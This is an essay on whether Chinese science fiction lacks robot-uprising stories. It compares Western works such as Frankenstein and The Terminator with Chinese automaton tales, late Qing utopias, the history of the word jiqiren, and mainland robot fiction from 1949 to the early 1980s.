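# Chinese science fiction and the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories

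## The claim that China has no Frankenstein or Terminator

Science fiction has existed in China since the last years of the Qing dynasty, at the start of the twentieth century. The genre has boomed in recent years. Hua Li, a scholar of Chinese literature at Montana State University, told Domino Theory that the reasons are government support and the worldwide success of the novelist Liu Cixin. The genre has also drawn interest from commentators on artificial intelligence. Polls find the Chinese public more hopeful about AI than the American public, and one popular explanation is that Americans, unlike the Chinese, grew up on stories in which machines turn on their makers. The usual examples of such stories are Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*, about a scientist and the living creature he assembles, and the film *The Terminator*, about a military computer that tries to exterminate humanity.

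Selina Xu, who leads research on China and AI policy for former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, contrasts Chinese and American science fiction in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* (The Ideas Letter, 2026). Xu follows a line of Chinese fiction from Liang Qichao's unfinished novel of 1902, which imagines China as a superpower in 2062, to the recent screen adaptations of Liu Cixin. The adaptations honour science, giant engineering works and organized human effort in the face of extinction. Xu calls this "utterly unlike" American stories, which tend towards dystopia and Promethean ambition, the wish to seize powers that belong to the gods. Xu does not write that Chinese authors never imagined a machine revolt, in which machines deliberately act against the people who made them, so readers have to infer that from the contrast.

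In *Uncanny Valets*, Amanda Rees, a historian of science at the University of York, writes that mistrust of intelligent machines fills Anglo-American popular culture, whereas China, Japan and South Korea are far more welcoming. Rees later qualifies much of this contrast, concluding that attitudes on both sides are more ambivalent than an East–West division allows. A Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, first described the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at an object that looks almost human.

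*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021), a comparison of Chinese and European principles for AI ethics, puts the claim more flatly, describing robots as assistants and companions in the Chinese vision and insurrectionists in the Western one. In *Do AIs Long for a Self-Generating World?*, the artist Wendi Yan recalls never hearing, while growing up in China, of any equivalent to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that runs amok in some versions. *From fiction to reality* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, opens with a version of the claim, describing a prize-winning Chinese story collection whose robots are roommates rather than conquerors. But it later quotes a 24-year-old science fiction reader in Beijing who sees many fictional robots as "either saviors or destroyers of human civilization".

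### A strong claim and a graded one

Virginia Conn, who studies Chinese science fiction at the Stevens Institute of Technology, makes a more careful claim. She told Domino Theory that robot uprisings are a heavy presence in American science fiction and do not appear nearly as often in Chinese work. This is a difference of degree, in which machine-revolt stories exist in China but are rarer or less central than in the United States. Yan's recollection suggests the stronger claim that China has no tradition of such stories.

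A well-known line of Chinese revolt stories would disprove the strong claim but not the graded one. To settle the graded claim, someone would have to count or sample comparable works in both countries. Conn hasn't done such a count, but offers a specialist's judgement, which is still better evidence than a childhood memory.

Most writers on the subject move quickly from the absence of such stories to its causes. Conn and her colleague Nathaniel Isaacson point to slavery, which in their view left Americans uneasy about handing household labour to anyone, robots included. Yan relays an argument from Yao Zhongqiu, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, that a religion in which God makes man and rules him as a master rules a servant teaches people to expect their own creations to rebel. Either explanation may be partly right, but both assume that the Chinese stories are missing,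 so neither is evidence that they are. The founding works of the Western tradition also came from England and Prague, so slavery might explain why Americans took to the theme so readily, but it hardly explains where the theme came from.

This contrast may also be too neat. It is already the premise of a Hollywood film, *The Creator* (2023), in which a technophobic America is at war with an Asia where people and robots live side by side. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) places the film in a long run of "techno-Orientalist" films, which project Western hopes and fears about technology onto Asian cities. An excerpt from a 2025 anthology on China and AI (Big Think, 2025) adds that talk of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI can serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. It also points to the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, which advises those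 on the righteous path to leave clever machines alone.

### What the Western tradition contains

The usual list of Western examples is *Frankenstein* (1818), Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and *The Terminator* (1984). The historian Stephen Mihm summarizes all four in the Taipei Times, and his summaries show how loosely they are related.

Frankenstein's creature is flesh and blood. He learns to speak and read poetry, but people see only a monster, and he eventually turns on his maker. Rees takes the story to be about a maker who failed to care for his offspring. On that reading, the novel is at least as much about neglect as about dangerous inventions. No machine rebels in *Erewhon*, where a traveller finds a country whose people long ago halted and reversed the development of machines so that none could ever become conscious. Butler had set out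 this worry nine years earlier in his essay "Darwin Among the Machines", where he predicted that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

*R.U.R.* is the first work on the list with a real uprising. A firm mass-produces artificial workers in a factory and sells them as equipment. The workers conclude that they are superior to their makers and kill off the humans. The play introduced the word "robot", though Čapek's robots are made of synthetic living matter, not metal. In *The Terminator*, the version most people now think of, a defence computer called Skynet becomes conscious, sees humans as a threat and goes to war with them.

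Two of the four works are about machine revolts. Later writers and critics placed the other two in the same tradition. Isaac Asimov, who disliked the theme, called the fear of being replaced by one's own creation the "Frankenstein complex", and the term came to be applied to machines. A comparison with China must either cover only machines and leave out *Frankenstein*, or also count Chinese stories about artificial people made of clay, leather or flesh.

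Number and popularity are two tests of whether a set of stories is a tradition. Mihm mentions a pair of novels from the late 1880s by Reginald Colebrooke Reade in which a railway locomotive becomes sentient and leads the world's machines in a war that nearly wipes out humanity. This is a complete robot-apocalypse story, meaning a machine revolt that ends, or threatens to end, human rule or human life as a whole, but almost nobody remembers it. A third test is continuity. Čapek described his play as the golem legend in modern form, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) refers to a past war against thinking machines as the "Butlerian Jihad". The last test is whether people use the stories as a common reference. Yan tells of the founder of an AI safety company who began his pitch to her with the golem, and English-language newspapers write "a Skynet scenario" and expect readers to understand. Like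 Reade's novels, a few obscure Chinese stories of machine revolt would not amount to a tradition by these standards, though they would show that Chinese writers could imagine such a revolt.

### Five kinds of plot

Arguments about robot stories become confused when the phrase "robots turning bad" covers everything from a botched command to the end of the world. A scale of five plot types distinguishes these cases.

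| Plot type | What the machine does | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient servant | Serves people as they wish | *The Electric Grandmother*: a bereaved family buys an android to mother the children |
| Harmful obedience | Does what people told it or built it to do, with harmful results | *WarGames* (1983): a military computer pursues its programmed objective to the edge of nuclear war |
| Disobedience | Refuses, evades or abandons its task without turning on anyone | *Her* (2013): an operating system leaves the man who has fallen in love with it |
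| Revolt | Acts against its makers on purpose | *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968): the computer HAL tries to kill the astronauts who plan to switch it off |
| Takeover or extinction | Revolts on a scale that ends or threatens human rule or human life | *The Terminator* (1984): Skynet wages war on humanity |

The table orders stories by what the machine is trying to do, not by how much damage results. *WarGames* is near the top because its computer, which Asia Times describes as ready to destroy civilization out of sheer literal-mindedness, never turns against anyone. The sorcerer's apprentice belongs in the same row. Mihm lists that tale among the forerunners of the robot rebellion, but the enchanted broom only keeps fetching water as the apprentice told it to.

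China could have few stories about machines that revolt and still have many about machines that ruin lives by doing as they were told. Readers of those stories would have some reason to fear AI.

### From stories to officials

The claim about fiction attracts attention because people hope to draw wider conclusions from it. They connect the two through the idea of an "imaginary", a widely shared picture of what a technology is for and what future it will bring. Schneider and Yu distinguish the imaginaries of groups from the imagination of an individual. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom they quote, held that images, stories and legends carry these shared pictures, which is why scholars look for imaginaries in novels and films. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, gives institutions a larger part, defining a technological imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that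 a society holds in common, that institutions keep stable and that people perform in public. Schneider and Yu insist on the plural because one country can hold several imaginaries at once.

With that idea in hand, the inference runs in four steps:

1. Chinese fiction lacks machine revolts.
2. The Chinese public therefore fears AI less.
3. Chinese elites (officials, leading scientists and company heads) share the public's imaginary.
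4. Those elites therefore rate an AI catastrophe as unlikely, where catastrophe means mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction.

Hardly anyone sets out every step from Chinese fiction to how likely Chinese officials think a catastrophe is. Fung and Etienne come closest. They link fiction to public opinion, and public opinion to the gentler wording of China's official AI principles, but they don't say how likely officials think a catastrophe is.

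Literary historians can test the premise about fiction by finding the stories, placing each on the scale and checking how widely known it was. Even the writers most sympathetic to the claim disagree about the fiction. Xu starts from a utopian novel and finds a utopian strain in the genre ever since, while Fung and Etienne write that Chinese literature has no tradition of describing a utopian future and hardly any of describing a dystopian one.

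Surveys and experiments can test whether stories make a public more or less fearful. A difference between China and the United States cannot settle the question alone, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) attributes Chinese optimism about AI to free and useful products, state promotion and the memory of rapid modernization, and does not mention fiction. Zilan Qian, in Asterisk, argues that the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught people to rush to adopt every new technology for fear of being left behind, which would make some of the optimism in the polls a form of anxiety.

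Japan complicates the idea that fiction drives opinion. The usual account of Japan resembles that of China. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reports the view that Americans picture the Terminator while the Japanese picture Astro Boy, a lovable robot hero, but adds that most Japanese families would rather not have a robot look after their elderly. Fung and Etienne concede that the Japanese remain fairly optimistic about AI despite *Akira*, the bleak 1988 animated film that helped inspire *The Matrix*. They attribute this optimism to long familiarity with robots in factories and hospitals. If familiarity can outweigh dark stories in Japan, it could also produce optimism in China, whatever Chinese writers had written.

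Chinese audiences may also know robot-apocalypse stories from foreign films such as *The Terminator*. Fung and Etienne observe that Chinese audiences flock to Hollywood blockbusters like everyone else, and Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond", according to the publisher's summary of *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023).

Showing that elites share the public's picture requires evidence of what they read, remember and write into policy. Some of this evidence is anecdotal. Fung, a leading AI researcher in Hong Kong, remembers a children's story about service robots that made her want to work on robots. The example of American executives is a reason not to read too much into such cases. Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all profess a love of science fiction, but Schneider and Yu remark that such men often treat its cautionary tales as blueprints.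 Xu met successful Chinese technology entrepreneurs in 2026 and heard about childhood hunger and the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution. Xu concluded that they most fear AI will bring a return to poverty and chaos, a fear that comes from their own lives.

According to an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, China's main AI plan sets out a national mission, tying AI to productive forces, national power and the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Officials could have arrived at that vision without being influenced by fiction.

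The direct evidence for the remaining conclusion, about catastrophe, is what officials, scientists and executives say and do about the danger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, though they have real latitude on questions where the leadership has not yet settled its view. Even if they sincerely think catastrophe is unlikely, that would not show that fiction led them to think so. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, reports that many Chinese philosophers are calm about existential risk partly because they doubt that machine intelligence will ever exceed human intelligence. That doubt is a forecast about technology, and people who hold it could change their minds as machines improve, whatever stories they grew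 up with.

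## Artificial people in Chinese writing before 1949

Histories of the Chinese robot usually begin with a tale in the *Liezi*, a collection of Daoist stories and sayings. King Mu of Zhou is travelling home from the far west when a craftsman named Yan Shi brings him a figure that walks, sings and dances. In Lionel Giles's 1912 translation of *Liezi, Book 5*, the king can hardly believe it is artificial. Near the end of the show, the figure winks at the king's concubines and makes advances to them. The king is ready to have Yan Shi killed, so the craftsman pulls the figure to pieces to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint.

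The king finds a full set of artificial organs inside the figure and tries removing them. The figure cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver, or walk without its kidneys. Delighted, the king wonders whether human skill is "on a par with that of the Creator" and takes both the craftsman and the figure home.

In Giles's translation, the king is angry because he thinks a real man is flirting with his concubines, and Yan Shi takes the figure apart to save his own life. Some modern retellings suggest that the king feared the machine. Bourne, in *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, writes that he was angry and fearful and ordered the robot dismantled. The tale doesn't explain the wink, which could be a risky joke that Yan Shi planned for his obedient servant or a mild case of disobedience. Either way, the figure doesn't revolt, and the only danger to Yan Shi comes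 from the king.

The tale's age is uncertain. King Mu reigned in the tenth century BCE, and tradition attributes the *Liezi* to a philosopher of the fifth century BCE, but the book reached its final form only around the fourth century CE. Scholars disagree about how much older material it preserves. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, places the tale more than 2,000 years ago, while Sun (2025), in *Peculiar Devices*, calls the *Liezi* a third-century work. Lydia Liu, a literary scholar, has linked the tale to a Buddhist sutra of 285 CE in which a king also receives an automaton. If the sutra is older, as the later dates for the *Liezi* would allow, the tale may have come from India.

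Later automaton tales are tamer. A Tang dynasty collection by Zhang Zhuo, who died around 730, describes several obedient servants. One is a wooden monk that begged for alms. When its bowl filled with coins, a mechanism made it speak, and according to Sun people were so eager to hear it that its inventor earned thousands in a day. Other wooden figures poured wine at parties, and sang and played music when a guest failed to finish a cup. A collection of 978 adds another servant, a mechanical maid who did the housework.

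Classical thinkers did distrust clever machines, but for other reasons. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with "peculiar devices". The *Zhuangzi* advises against clever machines, even a simple device for drawing water from a well. *AI Narratives*, the Berggruen Institute's report on a 2020 workshop, explains that relying on ingenious contrivances was thought to give a person a scheming mind. In both passages the danger lies in people, either the inventor who stirs up the public or the user whose character suffers, and neither passage is about a device with a will of its own.

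### Frankenstein as an image of China

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* had no Chinese translation until 1980, but Chinese political writers were referring to its monster by 1898. That year Yan Fu, a translator of Western social thought, published a Chinese version of a London newspaper article that compared China to a sleeping Frankenstein's monster that would fight tooth and claw if anyone woke it carelessly. The historian Rudolf Wagner has shown that English-language writers often made this comparison because they feared that a China equipped with Western technology might destroy its "creator". Yan Fu knew Shelley's novel and took the comparison as encouragement. In his commentary, he presented starting out as somebody else's monster as the way history moved forward.

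A week later the reformer Liang Qichao repeated the image in a speech in Beijing, and in 1899 he used it in a short parable in his essay "Talking about Animals". Liang overhears a man describing a visit to a British museum, where he saw an artificial monster shaped like a lion. A mechanism inside could make it pounce with the strength of a thousand men. Its English name was "Frankenstein", and the Chinese diplomat Zeng Jize had called it a "sleeping lion". The visitor tried to start it, but the rusted mechanism broke and hurt his hand. He said it would sleep forever unless someone replaced the mechanism. Liang thinks unhappily that the same might be true of China's 400 million people.

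Scholars have struggled to explain how Frankenstein came to be described as a lion. Zeng's 1887 English essay about China's sleep and awakening does not mention Frankenstein. The historian Ishikawa Yoshihiro found no document linking the two images and concluded that Liang had made up the connection. A later proposal is that Liang had heard about Tipu's Tiger, a life-sized automaton from the Indian kingdom of Mysore that shows a tiger mauling a British soldier. Visitors to a London museum could make it roar by turning a crank.

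The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Museum visitors used the crank so heavily in the 1870s that its handle fell off, and Zeng lived in Europe from 1879 to about 1885. But the museum had repaired the tiger by 1880, which leaves little time for Zeng to have seen it broken. Liang also wrote of a lion, but artists of the period often blurred the two animals, so this difference doesn't rule out the proposal.

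The parable means the same thing whatever its source. Liang feared that the monster would not wake, the opposite of what British writers feared. Sun Yat-sen, later the first president of the Chinese republic, used the figure in 1904 to argue that China would become the West's nightmare only if provoked. All three Chinese writers identified their country with the creature. A reader who knew Frankenstein only from their writing would have learned to hope for the monster's strength, but little about the risks of making one.

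### The story that lost its monsters

A story closer to Shelley's plot came to China through Japan. In "An Unscientific Story" (1903), by the American writer Louise Jackson Strong, a scientist creates living beings in his laboratory and they turn monstrous. Lu Xun, later modern China's most celebrated writer, was a student in Japan when he published a version called "The Art of Creating Humans" under a pen name in the magazine *Women's World*, in about 1905.

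Lu Xun's version is about 1,400 characters long and covers only the opening. The scientist watches a "human sprout" take shape. When two slits appear on it and open into eyes, he leaps for joy and races round the room. A reader who knew only this version would have taken the story as a celebration of science.

Lu Xun worked from a Japanese translation that had already cut the original heavily, so at least much of the horror was lost before the story reached Chinese. Its absence is therefore not enough to show that horror did not suit Chinese taste. The first Japanese adaptation of *Frankenstein*, an illustrated serial, had also dropped much of the novel and stopped when the creature asks for a mate, before the worst of his revenge. Bao Tianxiao, a popular writer and translator, published another Chinese version of Strong's story in the Shanghai newspaper *Shibao* in May 1906, under the same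 title as Lu Xun's. Two prominent writers had taken up the story within about a year, which shows some interest in the making of artificial life.

Strong's creatures are flesh and blood, so even her complete story would count only in a comparison broad enough to include *Frankenstein*.

### Machines that would do the work

By the late 1890s Chinese newspapers regularly covered machines, reporting on tractors and typewriters as well as workers and children injured by machinery. In *Techno-Utopias and Robots in China's Past Futures*, Smith describes an 1897 article in a Shanghai newspaper about new equipment for a wharf in Hangzhou. Smith translates its headline as "Rise of the Machines" and notes with amusement that this is also the title of a *Terminator* film, although the Chinese means something closer to "machines come into wide use". The writer was excited about the equipment but expected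 it to reduce wages and anger the workers, and did not suggest that the machines themselves might rebel.

Liang Qichao helped give such hopes and worries a place in fiction. Living in exile in Japan after the 1898 reform movement failed, he believed that a new nation needed new novels. According to *Chinese Science Fiction* (Song, Isaacson and Li, 2024), he founded the magazine *New Fiction* in 1902 largely to print his own unfinished novel, *The Future of New China*. Liang set it sixty years ahead, which would be 1962, as Bourne writes, not 2062, as Selina Xu writes in her essay. The novel is about political reform, so it is weak evidence about how Chinese writers imagined intelligent machines.

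Mechanical servants appear in *New Story of the Stone*, which Wu Jianren serialized in 1905 and 1906. Wu sent Jia Baoyu, the hero of China's most famous novel, *Dream of the Red Chamber*, into a future utopia full of flying machines and submarines. As soon as Baoyu arrives, a talking automaton in the form of a boy serves him tea. A wise Confucian emperor rules this country, and the machines are a sign of how well he governs.

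The philosopher and reformer Kang Youwei gave machine labour a larger role in his *Book of Great Unity*. Kang said he wrote it in 1884, but scholars date the full draft to 1902. The complete book appeared only in 1935, eight years after his death. In Kang's perfect society there are no slaves or servants, because machines "shaped like birds and beasts" do their work. People order meals by telephone, and a table may rise through the floor with the food on it. Workers, free of heavy labour, spend their time making art.

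Kang thought that machines had sharpened the struggle between workers and owners in his day, and that they would relieve suffering only once private ownership of capital had ended. He did not worry about the machines themselves. On Smith's reading, Kang believed that animals shared in *ren*, or humaneness, and so could suffer, but that mechanical creatures could not. A servant with no feelings has no grievance and no reason to rebel. Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.*, by contrast, can think for themselves.

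Kang wanted machines because they could replace slaves, and Wu's automaton pours the tea. Both men imagined machines as servants, but not that the servants might object. These examples complicate the picture in the Berggruen Institute report, which suggests that older Chinese ideas about immortals and spirits lead away from the Western view of AI as a slave to its human master.

### The word *jiqiren*

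The Chinese word for "robot" is *jiqiren*, literally "machine person", and it is older than "robot" itself. Cheng Lin, a scholar of German literature, traces its history in *RoboHumanities* (2025), the first Chinese monograph on robots from the perspective of literary studies. Huang (2026), in *Back to "Reality"*, a review of the book, reports Cheng's finding that *jiqiren* was not coined to translate "robot". Writers first used it for humanoid automata on show in Berlin around 1911, nine years before Čapek published *R.U.R.*

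Zhang Xinyan, an education researcher in Beijing, traces the history of the word in the newspaper article *远渡重洋，一个科技名词的百年浮沉* (2026). One early use is in the title of a 1911 article in the magazine *Dongfang zazhi*. The article, translated by Gan Yonglong, described a machine called Occultus that could supposedly sing, whistle and talk on command.

Chinese visitors had admired such devices for decades. In November 1879 the engineer Xu Jianyin saw a wax figure in Berlin with wheels under its feet and gears in its chest. His companion Zeng Jize, the diplomat in Liang's parable, traced a question in Chinese characters on the figure's palm, and it wrote a correct answer. It must have had a hidden human helper, but Xu called it the greatest marvel of his years abroad. A late Qing illustrated magazine introduced an American "iron man" with a furnace in its belly, a hat that served as a chimney and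 a cigar in its mouth.

News of *R.U.R.* and of robots at world's fairs led Chinese writers to use several competing names for robots in the 1920s and 1930s. Some transliterated "robot" as *laobotuo* or the mock-respectful "Mr Luobo". Another version, *loubo*, began with a character that suggests bowing in service. Others wrote "mechanical man", "automatic man" or "man-made man". Zhang Xinyan counts about 200 items on robots in more than 100 periodicals over two or three decades. A farmers' magazine ran a nine-part series in 1928 and 1929 that used American robots to discuss why Chinese science had stagnated. In July 1933 the Shanghai tabloid *Crystal* printed a piece by Zhou Yueran titled "The Dangerous Robot".

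*Jiqiren* eventually became the standard term for robots because readers found it short and easy to use. As late as 1985, the scholar Liu Haibo complained that it made robots sound too human and proposed *laopu*, "labour servant", which never caught on.

In *主持人的话*, an introduction to a group of journal articles on robots, Cheng warns against treating *jiqiren* as a simple equivalent of "robot". The Chinese term covers several older Western ideas, including the automaton and the android, each with its own stories. A count of Chinese robot stories based on a search for *jiqiren* will therefore miss early tales about "man-made men" and include mechanical curiosities that few English speakers would call robots.

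### Whether these texts form a tradition

Modern Chinese writers trace science fiction back to the tale of Yan Shi, which Sun notes is now widely regarded as ancient China's earliest work in the genre. Xinmin Weekly agrees but adds that such fiction then vanished from China while it flourished in the modern West. "Vanished" is too strong, given the wooden monk and the wine-pourers. Still, a handful of anecdotes spread over many centuries is not much of a tradition, and the fact that modern critics call an old tale science fiction doesn't show that it influenced later novelists.

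The break after the first modern works is better documented. Song and colleagues describe a genre with dormant periods so long that later writers took little from earlier ones, and each generation had to invent its own tradition, usually from foreign models. Late Qing authors read Jules Verne, often by way of Japanese translations, while those of the 1950s turned to Soviet fiction. During the war, from 1937 to 1945, Chinese writers published only about a dozen works of science fiction, roughly a third of them by Gu Junzheng. Wu Jianren's tea-serving boy therefore seems unlikely to have shaped the robots of later Chinese fiction.

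Before 1949, no Chinese tale of an artificial person was retold as widely or as continuously as *Journey to the West*, the sixteenth-century novel about the Monkey King. Late Qing writers produced many new versions of the novel, including two rival sequels in 1909 alone, and film-makers and animators across East Asia still rework it.

The surviving texts are also a poor basis for a count. Many late Qing novels were never finished, and scholars know some of them only by title. A forgotten story about a machine revolt may still turn up in an old magazine. None of the Chinese works described here contains a machine revolt, so they do not disprove the strong claim that China had no tradition of such stories. They also do not show that Chinese readers found the idea alien, since the Shanghai press was discussing dangerous robots by the 1930s.

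## Robots in mainland fiction and film, 1949 to 1999

After the Communists took power in 1949, the main official purpose of science fiction on the mainland was science popularization (*kepu*), or teaching science to the public, and most of its readers were children. Publishers replaced the genre's older name with "science-fantasy fiction", a literal translation of the Russian term, and grouped it with popular science writing under another Soviet label, "science belles-lettres". Kunze recounts in *Displaced Fantasy* that in 1956 Zheng Wenguang, a leading writer of the time, said the fantasy should build on results that scientists had already achieved and draw young readers into science.

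Soviet theory added two more rules, according to Wu Yan's introduction to Science Fiction Studies' *Special Issue on Chinese Science Fiction* (2013). A story should show how scientific minds arrive at new technology, and it should describe a communist future in which class struggle has ended and people live in harmony with nature. Chinese writers struggled with both rules because they had no idea what real scientists were thinking and did not know how to make drama out of a society without serious conflict. A robot uprising would have been very hard to fit into such a future.

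### Machines for the factory and the commune

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had a considerable influence on the robots of the early 1960s. According to Ruiying Zhang's *Integrating Humans with Machines*, the subject reached China mostly through Soviet publications. An early Chinese name for it meant "brain mechanism theory". In the mid-1950s translators settled on *kongzhilun*, "theory of control", which dropped the comparison between brains and machines. Chinese writers came to treat cybernetics mainly as a way to automate production.

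"Brain Broadcasting Station", by Cai Jingfeng and Zhao Shizhou, appeared in a national youth newspaper in February 1963. Heavy rain traps two teenagers collecting ore on a mountain. One puts on a steel helmet with a metal rod attached and broadcasts his thoughts to call for help. Earlier, in his father's empty office, he had watched a metal hand write that bio-electricity was a good method of automation, while his father steered it by thought from another room. Zhang suggests that the writers took the idea from a mind-controlled artificial hand at the Soviet pavilion of the 1958 Brussels world's fair. On the scale of five plot types, the hand is an obedient servant, though it has so little independence that it could hardly fit another type.

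Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog", from a 1963 collection for children, features a more capable robot. A boy named Xiao Fan receives a dog, Kaman, as a birthday present from his uncle, a biophysicist. Kaman leads lost children home from the suburbs and, when someone asks it to fetch a hat, finds a short cut after a single try. Xiao Fan begins to doubt that it is a real dog. His uncle takes him to a laboratory full of animals with iron skins, where scientists explain that Kaman has electronic eyes, microphones and a computer in its head, and that it improves through experience. Kaman remains an obedient servant, though a machine that rewrites its own behaviour could easily have become a threat in the story. The uncle assures the boy that no machine, however ingenious, can keep up with human and animal bodies.

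In Liu Xingshi's "The Rural Doctor" (1963), a robot examines the members of a farming commune and prescribes their medicine. It is a square box equipped with a stethoscope and other instruments. It misdiagnoses several difficult cases and the villagers complain, so the engineers attach a television through which human doctors can supervise. By the end the villagers call it "our doctor", and the narrator doubts that they would swap it for a living one. The misdiagnoses come close to harmful obedience, since the machine is doing what its makers built it to do, but Liu treats them as a fault for engineers to repair.

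### A Soviet robot with a scalpel

In its first three issues of 1963, the popular magazine *Science Pictorial* also serialized a translation of a story in which a machine actually revolts, "Siema" by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov. The robot in the story reads widely, acquires better senses and becomes conscious of itself. It starts to observe the scientist who made it, and eventually tries to cut him open alive to learn more about how the nervous system works.

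Official opinion was already turning against the idea that machines could think. In December 1963 Mao Zedong commented on a report about Soviet debates over cybernetics, and Zhang reads his comments as a rejection of that idea. The reasoning was Marxist: human thought grew out of labour and the social relations that labour creates, so a device without that history could calculate but not think. Wu Yunzeng, a mathematician at Peking University, made the same argument in the *People's Daily* in 1965.

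In 1966, as the Cultural Revolution began, *Science Pictorial* publicly criticized itself for printing "Siema". The editors now called it reactionary and anti-scientific to claim that machines were superior to humans and would dominate them. A reader's letter in another journal called the story "a capitalist thing with the coat of science popularization".

Zhang concludes that people on the Chinese side of this debate were worried about a theory of human thought, and had little fear of intelligent machines. That seems right about the critics, and it makes the gentle robots of the Mao years poor evidence that Chinese culture was at ease with machines. After 1966, a Chinese author who invented a robot with a mind and a grievance would have been contradicting Mao, though the editors who serialized "Siema" in 1963 evidently expected Chinese readers to enjoy it.

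### Iron Egg

Science fiction publishing then stopped almost completely for a decade. Henningsen (2020, *Little Smarty Travels to the Future*) knows of no science fiction even among the handwritten stories that people passed around in secret during the Cultural Revolution. Her study takes its title from a book by Ye Yonglie, who wrote a first version in the early 1960s but could not publish it until 1978.

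Little Smarty is a young reporter who strays into Future City and spends three days there. Crops are enormous, factories make artificial grain, and people control the weather. He stays with a family whose robot, Iron Egg, does the housework. Virginia Conn pointed out to Domino Theory that the mother is a researcher, and that the story makes clear she can be one because the robot does the chores. Nathaniel Isaacson connects such robots to an old socialist promise that the state would free people from household labour so they could join the productive workforce.

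Iron Egg is an obedient servant, and more people probably read about it than about any other Chinese robot of its time. The novel sold more than 1.5 million copies, and publishers printed at least 3 million copies of a 1980 comic-book version. The government had just made the "Four Modernizations" of agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology its central task, and Kunze describes a group of articles from 1980 in which critics judged the book against these goals. One complained that the robot was only a domestic servant and took no part in serious scientific exploration. In Kunze's account of these articles, no critic worried that a robot in the home might be dangerous.

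### From servants to moral codes

At a 2020 seminar summarized in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, Wu Yan said that attitudes toward robots changed during the science fiction boom of 1978 to 1983. Earlier stories, he said, drew no firm line between computers, robots and artificial intelligence, and presented all of them as educational and obedient. During the boom, the public began to care about the moral codes that should govern such machines. Later generations worried about rebellion and "intentional camouflage", which presumably means machines hiding their abilities or intentions.

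This outline fits the best-known works, but its dates are rough. Wu describes a progression within the boom years from robots to algorithms to machines that learn on their own, yet Xiao's robot dog was already learning in 1963. Chinese readers could also read about a robot's rebellion that year in "Siema", a translated story. Wu calls 1984 to 2000 a transitional period that scholars have not studied enough.

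Writers were still expected to teach science during the boom. Critics argued over whether the genre's "surname" was science or literature. Zhan Ling's *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* (2014) treats this dispute as the start of the genre's return to literary ambition. Tong Enzheng, an author and scientist, said that science fiction should spread a scientific view of life and need not convey particular facts. The critic Lu Bing replied that this would take away the genre's soul. In 1979 a newspaper article accused a Ye Yonglie story in which dinosaurs return to life of spreading scientific falsehoods. Wu Yan notes that such a charge was also political, because the Party regarded Marxism as the only correct science. Zhao Shizhou, co-author of "Brain Broadcasting Station", joined the criticism in a 1982 article, where he asked what murder, theft and eroticism had to do with science and technology.

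Much of the fiction that annoyed these critics appeared in regional popular science magazines. Kunze, who has read a good deal of it, identifies mind-reading gadgets, sensual pleasure and meetings with aliens as the three most popular themes. Robots are mostly in the background, running the farms and factories on one alien planet and doing the daily chores on another. The villains are human. Police use a "thoughts detector" to catch a spy who has murdered an expert, and a rich man in a country that is plainly the United States pays a scientist to clone a beauty queen.

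Kunze argues that writers set stories about unwelcome subjects abroad because they could not easily set them in socialist China. In "The Patent of Sassoon" (1980), a professor in "a certain developed country" builds a mind-reading computer in memory of his daughter, who killed herself after her fiancé deceived her. The computer works perfectly and shows him a world full of lies. This is a mild case of harmful obedience, and the author blames capitalism for the lies.

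Xiao Jianheng was also writing more ambitious robot fiction by this time. The Berggruen Institute's summary associates him with algorithms, machine learning and machines' awareness of their situation. 尉龙飞, a researcher at Chongqing University, counts "Robot Qiao'er Falls Ill", one of Xiao's stories from these years, among works that sharply criticized social reality. Neither description mentions a robot turning on people, and the title suggests a breakdown more than a revolt. Xiao had used a robot dog to teach children about computers in 1963, but authors could now use robots to discuss Chinese society.

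### The wife who did as she was told

Wei Yahua, a journalist from Xi'an, published "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife" in the magazine *Beijing Literature* in January 1981. The story is set in a future China with so few women that most men have to marry androids. Hua Li told Domino Theory that the shortage comes from a preference for sons, one of the story's targets. The narrator, a scientist, picks a submissive "traditional Chinese model" named Lili. She follows his orders so literally that she unintentionally destroys his valuable research papers, and he decides to divorce her because she is too obedient.

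Wei presented the story as a demonstration of flaws in the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction. Under these laws a robot must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Losing his papers does not physically injure the husband, so the first law gives Lili no clear reason to refuse, and the second requires her to obey. To avoid harming him through obedience, she needs some sense of what he values, which the laws do not provide.

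SF Encyclopedia's *Wei Yahua* treats the story's scientific argument as a pretence. Chinese science fiction still had to teach something, so Wei jokingly described Asimov's laws as an established creed of cybernetics in the bourgeois West and then refuted them. He was really mocking the ideal of the submissive wife and the gap between China's marriage law and actual marriages. That makes the story hard to use as evidence of attitudes to robots, though Hua Li finds in it some unease about giving machines a role in the family. Whatever Wei intended, the plot also works as a warning about machines that follow instructions too literally.

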